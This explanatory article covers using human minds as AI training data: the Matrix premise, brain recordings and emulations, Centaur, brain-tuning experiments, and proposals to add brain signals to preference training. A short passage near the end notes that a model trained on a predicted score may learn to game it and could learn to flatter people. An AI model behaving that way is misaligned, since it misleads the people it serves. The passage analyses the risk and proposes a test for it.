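# Human minds as training data for AI: brain recordings, brain emulations and the Matrix scenario

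## What does it mean to use a human mind as training data?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from training data, the examples or feedback that developers use to adjust the numbers inside it. Most of this data so far has been things people made, such as text, pictures, recorded speech and computer code. Human minds could in principle supply it more directly. A laboratory can record the activity of living brains and train a model on the signals. If the technology ever arrives, a laboratory could also run a working copy of a brain on a computer and train a model on what the copy does. A powerful AI might also keep people, or copies of people, to get data from them.

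### The Matrix and the processor story

The familiar picture of machines keeping people for some use comes from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film by Lana and Lilly Wachowski. Neo, a hacker, discovers that his world is a computer simulation of 1999 and that his real body lies in a pod about two centuries later. A global machine intelligence runs the simulation and "farms humans as living batteries" (SF Encyclopedia, *Matrix, The*). In a speech quoted by Wheeler (2017) in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, Morpheus, who leads the crew that wakes Neo up, claims that a human body gives off more bioelectricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTUs of heat. The machines combine this energy with "a form of fusion" and use the simulated world to keep the captives under control.

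*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes in passing that there are more efficient ways to make heat and electricity than using humans. Fans of *The Matrix* have long explained away this problem with the plot by saying that the machines used human brains as processors in an earlier draft, and that studio executives had the idea cut because audiences would not follow it.

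The evidence for this is thin. Wheeler calls the story a matter of "persistent rumors". Game Rant, an entertainment site, reports that the Wachowskis said they had planned a neural network made of people, but it treats the studio's motive as rumour. Slaughter Free America's *Animals in The Matrix* reports that a search for evidence of the earlier draft found none.

The promoters of *The Matrix* commissioned a short story by Neil Gaiman, "Goliath", for their online campaign before the film's release, according to The Independent's *Fragile Things, by Neil Gaiman*. Its narrator comes to believe that he and everyone else are "central processing units or just cheap memory chips" for a computer the size of the world. At one point a missile strike kills two hundred thousand captives wired in parallel, and his surroundings melt away until a backup takes over. The fan site Matrix Resolutions, which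 retells the plot in *Matrix Comics*, speculates that the narrator's line could be what the Wachowskis first meant Morpheus to say. The blog Dynamic Subspace reports that Gaiman had read the film's script before he wrote the story, so he may have found the idea there, but he may also have made it up.

Viewers could also think of the processor idea on their own. On 10 April 1999, ten days after the film opened in the United States, a member of a mailing list offered his own "protective rewriting" in which the battery became "some kind of handy processor". He mentioned no earlier draft. Jim F. (1999), replying in *Re: Matrix Shmatrix*, pointed to Dan Simmons's Hyperion novels, where AIs secretly borrow processing capacity from the brains of people who travel through a network of teleportation doors. The idea therefore appeared in science fiction before the film, and it is part of the film's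 official tie-in fiction, but its place in an early script is unconfirmed.

Training data changes another system, which keeps the change after the data is gone. This makes using a captive as a source of training data different from using one as a battery or a processor. A processor is useful only while it runs. If the machines could already predict a captive's every answer, they could still use the captive as a processor, but they would learn nothing from the answers.

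### Three versions, and which of them exist

People often run the three versions together, and they differ a great deal in how real they are.

Researchers already train AI models on recordings of living brains, or brain data. They make these recordings with sensors on the scalp (electroencephalography, EEG), scanners (functional magnetic resonance imaging, fMRI) or surgically implanted electrodes. Some of the resulting models work out which words a paralysed person is trying to say. Research on animals comes closer to pure prediction. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the first standardised tests in which a model has to forecast a nervous system's future activity from recordings of its past activity and a map of its wiring. The recordings are partial, because EEG and fMRI can cover a whole brain but cannot pick out individual neurons,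 while implanted electrodes can pick out neurons but reach only hundreds or thousands of them.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so no emulation yet exists to act as a teacher for AI. An emulation would be a computer model that goes through the same internal steps as the brain it copies. Developers could then train an ordinary AI model to imitate the emulation's answers, or even its internal states, a technique known as distillation when the teacher is another AI model. The emulation work that Zanichelli and colleagues survey has so far reproduced only particular behaviours of a worm and known circuit activity in a fly. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky writes more generally that people who live as software "certainly aren't possible today", but that he would bet on their becoming possible eventually.

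An AI that keeps people as a source of data does not exist either. It would need power over people that no AI system has, and a reason to want what they could supply. In *The Matrix*, each captive has a body in a pod, wired to a virtual world. The captives could also be digital copies of people. Cold Takes points out that a digital person could exist purely as software, with no connection to a body. Only this version depends on emulation, or something like it.

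AI companies already use human minds as a source of training data in a milder way than the Matrix scenario. They pay people to write example answers and to rate the answers that models give, and they train on the results. These people earn wages and can leave, whereas the people in the Matrix scenario's pods are held captive.

The separation matters because people easily take evidence for one version as evidence for another. An implant that turns attempted speech into text is little help in predicting when anyone will copy a mind, and a good argument that no AI would bother keeping people in pods has no bearing on brain recording.

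### What training data does to a model

A model is a long list of numbers, together with fixed rules for using them to turn an input into an output. Training changes the numbers. For example, a language model might be trained on this sentence from somebody's diary: "On Sundays we walked to my grandmother's house."

The training program feeds in the sentence up to "grandmother's", and the model produces a prediction in the form of a probability for every word that might come next. Suppose it gives "house" a probability of 0.10. The program then compares the prediction with the word that is actually there and computes an error. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word:

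L = −ln(0.10) ≈ 2.30

A perfect prediction, with probability 1, would give an error of zero. Next comes the adjustment. For each number *w* in the model, the program works out how the error would change if *w* went up slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*

Here ∂L/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with *w*, and η sets the size of the step. If the model now gives "house" a probability of 0.12, the error falls to about 2.12. The program repeats this across an enormous number of examples, and the numbers settle into values that predict the data well. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has already had most of its training, using a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset.

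Brain recordings fit the same scheme. The input might be a second of signals from implanted electrodes, and the right answer might be the word the person was trying to say. The input might also be the signals up to some moment, in which case the right answer is the signals that come just after it.

The error depends only on how closely the model's output matches the example, not on why the diarist wrote "house". If the examples have no bearing on a question, they produce no error to correct, so the model's answer to that question comes from its other training.

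### A record and a source that answers back

A diary or a file of brain signals is a fixed dataset. Going through it many times helps the program up to a point, but repetition adds no new facts to the data. A person, however, can answer new questions.

A toy case shows how much a trainer can gain by choosing the questions. Suppose a model has to learn the highest price a certain woman would pay for a bicycle, which is known only to be between $0 and $1,000. A record of her yes or no to ten past offers at random prices will on average leave a range of about $167 in which her limit could lie. If the trainer chooses the ten offers instead, each can go in the middle of the remaining range, so each answer cuts the range in half, and ten answers narrow it to about $1 (1,000 divided by 2 ten times over). Real preferences are messier than a single fixed limit, so the advantage will usually be smaller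 than this, but it does not go away. The record also might not mention bicycles at all.

The main difference between a recording and an emulation as training material is that an emulation, if it worked, would respond to situations nobody had recorded. A recording holds only what the brain did while the equipment was on. A living person can also respond to new situations, but gets tired, answers at the speed of speech or typing, and remembers the previous question. Cold Takes notes that software can run at different speeds and in many copies. Unlike with a living person, an operator could presumably also save a copy's state, ask a question, then restore that state before asking a different one, so that the first question had no effect on the second answer.

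A language model trained on everything a person ever wrote will also answer questions day and night, but its answers come from the person's writing rather than from their mind.

### Simulation and emulation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction. A *simulation* produces the same outputs as the original system, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but not necessarily through the same internal chain of causes. An *emulation* produces the same outputs by carrying out that same chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

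Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can imitate the author's style and opinions convincingly on topics the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible one. An emulation would use the memory trace itself, copied along with the rest of the brain, and either recall the event or report having no memory of it.

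Zanichelli and colleagues explain this in terms of information. A diary carries far less information than one would need to determine the state of its writer's brain, so a great many different brains, with different childhoods, could have produced the same pages. Training on the pages gives no way to tell which brain did.

Brain recordings should rule out more of the candidates than a diary does, because they carry traces of activity that never reaches the page. But a model that learns to predict recordings is still learning to match outputs, which are now neural activity instead of words. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings of a brain are often not enough to determine a model's parameters uniquely, which is one reason researchers also want experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure what follows. A model trained on recordings is therefore a simulation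 unless someone has built the brain's causal structure into it by other means. An AI that learns from an emulation's answers would likewise be a simulation of that emulation.

Zanichelli and colleagues treat a model's accuracy as separate from whether it is an emulation, and as something to measure by comparing the model's predictions with the living original. A crude emulation could do worse than a good simulation on most everyday questions. No one yet knows how much detail is enough, and experts disagree. Neurons and their connections may be sufficient, or an emulation may also need hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and individual molecules.

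In Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses the words differently. He calls digital people "simulations" and introduces them through a video-game version of the American football player Jerry Rice, which grows more realistic with each edition until it gives interviews and files its taxes just as the real Rice would. Karnofsky writes that it would then have a mind that works like Rice's. Under the 2008 definitions this does not follow, because different machinery can produce the same behaviour. In practice the difference may be smaller than it seems, because to get *everything* right, including what Rice would say about an afternoon when he was six that he never mentioned to anyone, the game's designers would need information that exists only in his brain. Karnofsky expects that digital people, if they are ever created, will come from scanning brains.

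### Why a running mind may call for different treatment

Moral status is the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake. A file of brain signals has no interests, though copying it, selling it or training a model on it may well wrong the person whose brain it came from. It is much less clear whether a running emulation has interests. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a detailed digital copy of a person putting a virtual hand on a virtual stove. The copy receives the signals of a burn, processes them as the person's brain would, cries out and pulls the hand away. Karnofsky believes that a sufficiently detailed and accurate copy would be conscious in the way people are, and he expects that view to be common, though not universal, among philosophers of mind. If he is right, a developer who puts ten thousand questions to an emulation that detailed, and resets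 it after each one, is doing this to a conscious being. So are the researchers in qntm's short story "Lena", who copy a man's brain scan and set the copies to work.

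## How are recordings of human thought used to train AI?

Most recordings of human thought are records of behaviour, such as the choices people made in an experiment or the answers they gave an interviewer. Fewer record people's brain activity at the time. Behaviour is much easier to collect, so brain data is only worth having if it adds information that behaviour doesn't provide.

### Records of behaviour

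Psych-101 is a dataset of 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) assembled it in *Centaur*, rewriting every experiment as plain text so that a language model could process a gambling game and a memory test in the same format. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to create a model called Centaur. Training counted errors only on the words that recorded a person's choice, so the model wasn't trained to reproduce the instructions. Llama's original parameters stayed fixed, and only a small set of added parameters, 0.15% of the original number, was trained. This took about five days on one graphics processor.

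Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested Centaur on them. Llama's average error, the negative logarithm described earlier, was 0.58, and Centaur's was 0.44. This means that Llama typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 0.56, and Centaur about 0.64. Specialised psychological models, each written for one kind of experiment, had an average error of 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Centaur also beat Llama on tasks that were missing from its training data, including a familiar game with magic carpets in place of spaceships. On logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out, Centaur still predicted poorly, with an error of 1.65, but did better than Llama, whose error was 1.92.

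Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but critics doubt this. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that hidden regularities in Psych-101 may account for part of Centaur's success. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) credits the project with bringing so many experiments into one format, but mainly argues that predicting behaviour does little to explain it. Both objections matter less to someone who only wants a model that chooses as people do. Still, Centaur simulates people rather than emulating them, since it learned only to match their choices.

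Centaur models people in general, but Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict particular individuals in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. In the revised version of the work, Claude Opus 5.5 then received one person's transcript and was told to answer as that person would. The participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American questionnaire, twice, two weeks apart.

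| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned for the task | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

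People often quote an older, higher figure for these agents, 85%, and *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats it. It means that the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. On the revised numbers, a program that always gave the sample's most common answer would score about 75% by that measure (59.3 divided by 79.5). Using the interview improves accuracy by nine percentage points over using demographic facts, but the ratio makes the agents look closer to the people than they are.

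The interviews did little or nothing to help predict how people played games for real money. Without fine-tuning, none of the agents predicted a person's choices better than the sample's average choice did, and they favoured the highest-earning options too much. The fine-tuned model had a slightly smaller error than the average choice, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer and overestimated their generosity. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how far they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Much of each interview was also redundant. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

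For most of these agents, the interview transcript was put in the model's prompt without changing its weights, so the interviews were not strictly training data. Only the fine-tuned version was trained on interviews. It was trained on other participants' interviews and answers before predicting a new person's answers.

### Brain activity as a side signal

Brain recordings might supply some of what people leave out of their accounts of themselves. *WBE and DRL* (short for whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning), written by Gwern Branwen in 2018, describes a way to train AI on such recordings. Branwen credited the idea to an online commentator called starspawn0. He wrote that most discussions of artificial brains assume engineers must either train a network from scratch or copy one person's brain almost neuron by neuron. He proposed a method in between, brain imitation learning,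 in which an ordinary network learns an ordinary task with brain activity as extra guidance. The aim is for the network to learn what human brains have in common, so it doesn't need to resemble any particular person. Branwen thought it plausible that a network trained this way could reach general intelligence long before anyone emulates a brain.

The details vary between experiments, but the procedure usually goes like this:

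1. People look at pictures or listen to stories while a scanner or electrodes record their brains.
2. The network processes the same pictures or stories, and the training program reads off the network's internal activity.
3. The program makes the two comparable. A scan may hold 40,000 measurements where the network has 768 numbers, so researchers add a small translating layer or compress the recording.
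4. The program computes the usual error on the task, and a second error for the mismatch between network and brain.
5. It adjusts the network to reduce the two errors together, then moves on to the next example.

Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, write the combined error as:

total error = (1 − α) × task error + α × mismatch

Here α sets how much weight the mismatch with the brain gets. Suppose α is 0.1, the task error is 0.40 and the mismatch is 0.90, which makes the total 0.45. If a change to the network raised the task error to 0.41 but cut the mismatch to 0.70, the total would fall to about 0.44, so training would favour that change. The network would become slightly less accurate on its training examples but more like a brain. Researchers hope that a more brain-like network will do better on examples it wasn't trained on. Once trained, the network needs only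 pictures or sound as input, so nobody has to be in a scanner.

Branwen was surprised that early experiments of this kind worked at all. He did not claim that they beat the best methods, and he suspected that a simpler approach with far more data would usually do better.

### What the experiments found

An early experiment used brain data to decide how heavily to weight each training example. Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2018), in *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, used fMRI scans of one adult looking at 1,386 photographs. From the scans, they estimated how clearly this person's brain had registered each photograph as, say, an animal, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained an image classifier with heavier penalties for errors on the clearer cases, so an error on a photograph with a score of 0.9 carried 1.9 times the normal penalty. Accuracy improved for all four categories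 they tried (humans, animals, buildings and foods). The improvement was large when the classifier used a hand-designed description of the edges in a picture, the standard method before 2012. It was smaller with features from a neural network, and Fong and colleagues suggest that those features may already contain some of the information the brain data provided.

Work on language followed. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, fine-tuned the text model BERT on fMRI and on MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The tuned model predicted fMRI recordings better than the original. Because a model can get better at predicting brain recordings without getting better at anything else, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*,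 examined whether such training also helps with other tasks.

In one study, researchers used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from a radio programme. They trained three small speech models, with about 90 million parameters each, to predict a listener's scan from the audio, separately for each listener. After training, two of the models matched new recordings from the brain's language areas 30% better than before. The third, OpenAI's Whisper, showed no significant improvement on this measure, but all three got better at other tasks, such as identifying the sounds in a sentence or working out what a spoken command was asking for. The exception was recognising emotion, where one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse.

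Moussa and colleagues also ran the training with shuffled scans, which belonged to other parts of the audio, and those models generally did worse than the untouched originals. This is good evidence that the content of the scans mattered. A different control is awkward for anyone who hopes that brains hold something unique. The researchers replaced the scans with the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model, for the same stories. On the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most, the speech model that learned from Llama 2 did slightly better than the one that learned from people. The benefit of brain-tuning also shrank as the speech models got bigger, which is bad news for its use in the much larger models that companies sell, unless more recordings make up the difference. (Moussa and colleagues did find that more brain data gave larger gains.)

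Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) tried the method across languages in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, using the brain activity of bilingual people as they read stories. Maël Donoso (2026), whose proposals build on this line of work, writes in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that six participants were enough to improve the models.

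Aquino and colleagues extended this approach from sight and language to decisions. Six epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains watched a sequence of images and pressed one button for the current target and another for anything else. The target alternated between two images, switching each time they found it. The researchers recorded 371 neurons over 17 sessions and trained a small network on the same sequences. The network got 96.7% of new test steps right without brain data and 98.7% with it. In a second experiment, nine people drove a virtual car while wearing EEG caps, and the recordings guided a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures of streets. Its error fell from 0.080 to 0.071 at the best setting.

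These gains are hard to interpret. The researchers chose the best of ten values of α using the same test that produced the 98.7% score. The button task follows a simple rule, and they generated 26,000 test steps by computer, so they could have generated more training steps as easily and might have got the same improvement without patients. They also left out 5 of the 110 driving runs, in which the error shot up and never recovered. To check whether any extra signal would have helped, they replaced the brain data with random noise, which did worse. But real recordings have patterns that random noise lacks, and Aquino and colleagues accept that structured noise in the brain data might explain part of the benefit.

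### An EEG result that came from the order of the pictures

Recordings can also mislead researchers. In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported, in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, that a network could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with about 83% accuracy. They then trained an image classifier to reproduce the EEG features, so that it would sort pictures somewhat as a brain does. Branwen's essay lists the study as an example, and Donoso still cites it as foundational.

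However, the six volunteers had seen the pictures in blocks, with all 50 pictures of one kind in a row. EEG signals drift over a session as electrodes dry out and people get tired. Since the test recordings came from the same blocks as the training recordings, a network could use the drift to identify the block and get the right answer without detecting anything about the picture. An image classifier trained on features that only track this drift learns nothing from the brain about objects. *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (Ren Li and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy fell to about chance, which is 2.5% with 40 kinds of object, when people saw the pictures in random order.

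A more recent EEG experiment avoids this mistake and attempts a much easier task. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed ten people AI-generated images in random order, each with its text prompt, and asked whether they were satisfied with the result. Each person completed 130 trials. The best decoder, pretrained on large collections of other EEG recordings, predicted their answers from brain activity before the button press with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

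When the decoder detects dissatisfaction, a language model rewrites the prompt and the image generator tries again. Zhang and colleagues report that users were more satisfied on average. At this stage the brain signal steers the output but doesn't train any model, so the generator's parameters stay the same. The participants were healthy students with a mean age of 21.5. For people like them, a button would work better because the decoder is wrong in about one trial in five. The system is intended for people with conditions such as ALS, who may be unable to press a button.

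### Donoso's two proposals

Donoso wants to use signals like these in training itself. He argues that text is a filtered product of the brain, and that a recording might capture hesitation, confidence or effort that the text does not show. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. He works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, so he has a professional stake in brain data proving useful.

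He calls his first method reinforcement learning from human brain. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making a language model more helpful. In the ordinary version, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings, with a penalty for straying too far from the version they started with. Donoso adds one term, and training then tries to make the average of this quantity as high as possible:

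*r*(*x*, *y*) + α × *B*(*x*, *y*) − β × log [π_new(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and *r* is the reward model's score. *B* is a number that researchers derive from activity in brain regions that respond to reward and value. The last term, the penalty, compares the probabilities that the new model and the reference model (the starting version) give to the answer. The settings α and β control how much the brain signal and the penalty count.

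Suppose α is 0.2 and two answers carry the same penalty, so the penalty can be ignored. Answer A has a rating of 0.6 and a brain signal of −0.5. Answer B has a rating of 0.5 and a brain signal of 0.4.

A: 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.50

B: 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58

Answer A ranks higher on ratings alone, but answer B overtakes it once α, the weight given to the brain signal, passes about 0.11. A developer's choice of α can therefore decide which answer the model learns to prefer.

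During training, the model produces many answers that no person in a scanner has seen. Donoso therefore expects that another model would have to predict *B* from existing recordings, just as the reward model predicts ratings. A known risk is that a language model trained to raise a predicted score may find answers that get a high score but that nobody would like. The new term adds a second predictor with the same risk.

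Donoso's other method, chain of thought from human brain, applies to reasoning. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can reward good steps as well as good answers. Donoso would record people as they reason and look for signals, mostly from the front of the brain, that a line of thought has become unreliable. The formula is similar, except that it scores each possible next step and subtracts the brain signal, so a step that tends to make people doubt loses points. If nearly every possible next step loses points, the model could go back and try a different route. Donoso acknowledges that hard problems take people hours or days, much longer than a scanning session, and that findings from short puzzles may not carry over to them.

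He cites Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence for using brain signals to align models with people's preferences. Their result supports the narrower claim that EEG can reveal whether someone is satisfied with an image. Nobody has yet shown that adding *B* to the formula produces a better language model than ratings alone, and it isn't clear that the recordings would be worth their cost.

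### Judgement or momentary liking

In the example with answers A and B, the formula favors B whether or not B is the better answer. The low signal for A might reflect a real doubt that the person's rating failed to express. But B might also be flattering, and its signal might reflect a brief pleasure that the person was right to discount.

Donoso thinks it is an advantage that some of the brain's valuations are automatic, because this makes them somewhat objective. Here it seems to be a disadvantage, because a reaction that comes before any thought is not a considered judgement, even if it may be hard to fake.

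Zhang and colleagues' experiment cannot settle the matter. Their decoder learned from button presses, so any mismatch between the brain signal and the button press counted as the decoder's error. They also asked people to rate each image again immediately, and dropped the trials in which the two ratings differed. Dropping them made sense for training a decoder on clean data, but trials where people change their minds would probably reveal the most about hesitation.

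A better test would collect pairs of answers like A and B, on which the rating and the brain signal disagree. Some pairs should set a pleasant but false answer against an unwelcome true one. Days later, the same people would judge the pairs again, after a chance to check the facts and without seeing their earlier ratings. If the original brain signal predicted these later verdicts better than the original rating alone, it would contain some information about people's considered judgement. If it instead favoured the pleasant falsehoods, adding it to the formula would train the AI to flatter people. The signal should also predict the later verdicts better than simpler measures, such as how confident people say they are or how long they take to answer.

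The later verdicts would need repeating too, because people are inconsistent. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same survey answer only 79.5% of the time after two weeks. Until someone runs such a test, another of Donoso's suggestions, weighting each rating by signs of confidence in the brain, looks easier to defend. A mistaken signal could then give a rating too much or too little weight, but it could not reverse a person's preference.

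## Is brain data worth collecting when text and behaviour are cheaper?

Brain recordings can improve an AI model a little, but spending the same money on more text or more ratings might improve it further. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that recording brains on a large scale would make sense in two situations, when the recordings supply more information per dollar than behaviour does or when they supply information that nobody can get from behaviour.

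### Bits per dollar

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 32 equally likely keys settles five such questions, so it conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A channel's information rate is the number of bits per choice times the number of choices per second, with a deduction for errors. Cost then comes in like this:

bits per dollar = bits per second × 3,600 / cost of one hour

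Suppose someone earns $20 an hour for typing answers and conveys 10 bits per second, while an hour of fMRI costs $600 and yields 7 bits per second. A dollar then buys 1,800 bits of typing or 42 bits of fMRI data. These prices are made up for illustration, but at similar prices fMRI would have to become about 43 times cheaper or more informative to match typing.

Mineault and colleagues gathered the best information rates that researchers had reported by 2024:

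| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | about 39 |
| Overt behaviour of many kinds | about 10 |
| Implanted electrodes (handwriting, speech, cursor control) | 6.6 to 13.3 |
| fMRI (text and images) | 3.2 to 7.0 |
| EEG, spelling with flickering keys | 16.9 |
| EEG, other free spelling | 1.3 |
| Functional ultrasound (intended movements) | 0.09 |

The flickering keys produce the highest rate of any brain recording here. Each key flashes at its own frequency, and activity in the visual parts of the brain matches the frequency of the key the person is looking at. But this only shows where the person is looking, which an eye-tracking camera can measure much more cheaply. Mineault and colleagues also consider the method less relevant to training AI.

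They also doubt that fMRI could ever be cheap enough, because every hour of scanning requires a dedicated room, a technician and coolant for the magnet. That leaves implanted electrodes, which require surgery, and functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow. The ultrasound figure is tiny, but it comes from a very small volume of brain, and imaging a larger volume might raise it a lot.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

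The rate given for speech is four times higher than the rate for overt behaviour in general, even though speech is a kind of overt behaviour, because the two figures come from different calculations. A listener who can guess the next word from context learns little from hearing it, and estimates differ in how much they allow for this.

The same problem affects brain recordings. In March 2026, Smithsonian Magazine reported on a study in which two people with paralysis typed on a virtual keyboard through brain implants, one of them as fast as an able-bodied person texts. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* gives the speed and accuracy in its title. This performance works out at about 8.4 bits per second if the 26 letters and the space are all equally likely. But English is predictable, so a reader who uses context gains only about one bit per character, which puts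 the same typing below 2 bits per second.

A newer measure addresses a different weakness, the small vocabularies of many decoders. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) multiplies the information a decoder conveys about the words it supports by the chance that the user wants one of those words. Suppose a user is equally likely to want any of 1,000 words. A decoder that supports 50 of them and makes no errors conveys 5.64 bits when the user wants one of those 50, but that happens only 5% of the time, so it averages 0.28 bits per word. A decoder that supports all 1,000 and is right half the time averages 3.98 bits.

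On this scale, two implant systems with vocabularies of 125,000 words conveyed 72% and 94% of the word information in everyday English. The non-invasive systems, which record from outside the skull, conveyed between 0.3% and 3.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the implant users were trying to speak, whereas participants in the non-invasive experiments were listening to stories or watching films. Still, the gap is so large that cheap sensors seem unlikely to match implanted electrodes soon.

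### The largest collections

Researchers and companies have responded to the noise by recording for longer. *LibriBrain* (2025) contains over 50 hours of MEG from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories, five times more than the next comparable dataset. *LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) extended this to about 80 hours and added about 40 minutes from each of 32 other people.

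The model had to identify which of 50 words a person had just heard, and it was counted as correct if the right word was among its top ten guesses, so chance accuracy was 20%. Including the first person's 80 hours of recordings in the training data raised accuracy for the other 32 people by about 15 percentage points. Training on only about ten minutes of a newcomer's own recordings, instead of all of them, made no significant difference. This could lower the cost of collecting brain data, because long recordings from one volunteer can apparently save everyone else a lot of time in the scanner.

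Mantegna and colleagues concentrated on one person because earlier work had found that hours per person matter more than total hours. Conduit, a start-up in San Francisco, has instead recorded thousands of people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*, the company says it did this over six months in a basement studio, using a helmet that combines several kinds of sensor. It collected roughly 10,000 hours, an average of no more than about five hours per person. Conduit wants to decode the meaning of what people are about to say or type from their brain activity in the preceding seconds.

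Another start-up, Sabi, is developing a beanie lined with EEG sensors. Futurism relays a report that Sabi trained its model on 100,000 hours of data from about 100 volunteers. That would be about 1,000 hours each on average, or 125 eight-hour days.

Totals like these don't show how much a decoder can learn. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that recording the right task in the right language can matter as much as the number of hours. Finding out whether Conduit's breadth or Sabi's depth works better would require testing both companies' decoders on the same new people doing the same task.

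*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's Brain2Qwerty, which reconstructs sentences from the brain activity of people typing them. Thirty-five healthy volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them during EEG or MEG recordings. According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, the first version had a character error rate of 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG.

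For the second version, nine volunteers typed about 22,000 sentences over ten hours each in an MEG scanner. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports that this version got 61% of words right on average, and 78% for the best participant. Results like this should be checked for shortcuts, since the EEG study turned out to have detected the order of the pictures. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested Brain2Qwerty by replacing the MEG signals with artificial ones that kept the timing of the recordings. Character accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to chance, so the decoder does depend on brain activity.

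Some of the second version's fluency comes from a language model that turns the decoder's noisy guesses into sentences. For one participant, it produced "had she not fallen down the stairs" when the actual sentence was "cars are not allowed on this road". With the language model, the system gets more words right than the decoder does alone, but also more characters wrong.

A decoder that gets most words right could be life-changing for a paralysed person, although The Next Web (2026) points out that this one learns from typing, which its intended users can't do. It makes no sense as a way to gather text for AI training. According to The Decoder, the useful signal comes mainly from the motor cortex, which controls the fingers, and a keyboard already records what the fingers do almost perfectly. If the sentences averaged seven words, like the two above, 90 hours of scanning covered about 154,000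 words, roughly a long novel. The recordings are worth collecting for training only if they contain something useful that the text doesn't.

### How much could a brain supply?

At 10 bits per second, 10,000 hours of recording would contain:

10,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 × 10⁸ bits, or about 45 megabytes

At 10 bits per second, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day and lives for 80 years would produce about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 2.1 gigabytes.

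Leading developers mostly keep the size of their training sets secret, but Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model behind Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At four characters per token and one bit per character, this is about 7.5 terabytes of information, or some 3,600 lifetimes. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with anything from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion plausible. It expected developers to have used all of this text by some point between 2026 and 2032. On the same assumptions, 300 trillion tokens equal about 71,000 lifetimes.

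If text does run short, other sources of human data will become more valuable. But there is plenty of behaviour left to record first. Eight billion people acting at 10 bits per second would produce about 1,400 times Epoch AI's estimate every year. Nearly all of it goes unrecorded, and microphones, cameras and keyboards could capture much of it without a single brain scan. (Whether people would or should agree to this is a different matter.)

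These sums count only information that someone could read out as behaviour. The raw recordings in LibriBrain100 take up hundreds of gigabytes, while its 104 hours would come to less than half a megabyte at 10 bits per second. Much of the difference is noise or brain activity unrelated to the story. Some of it may still be useful, and a model that learns to match brain activity, as in brain-tuning, can use patterns that no decoder has put into words.

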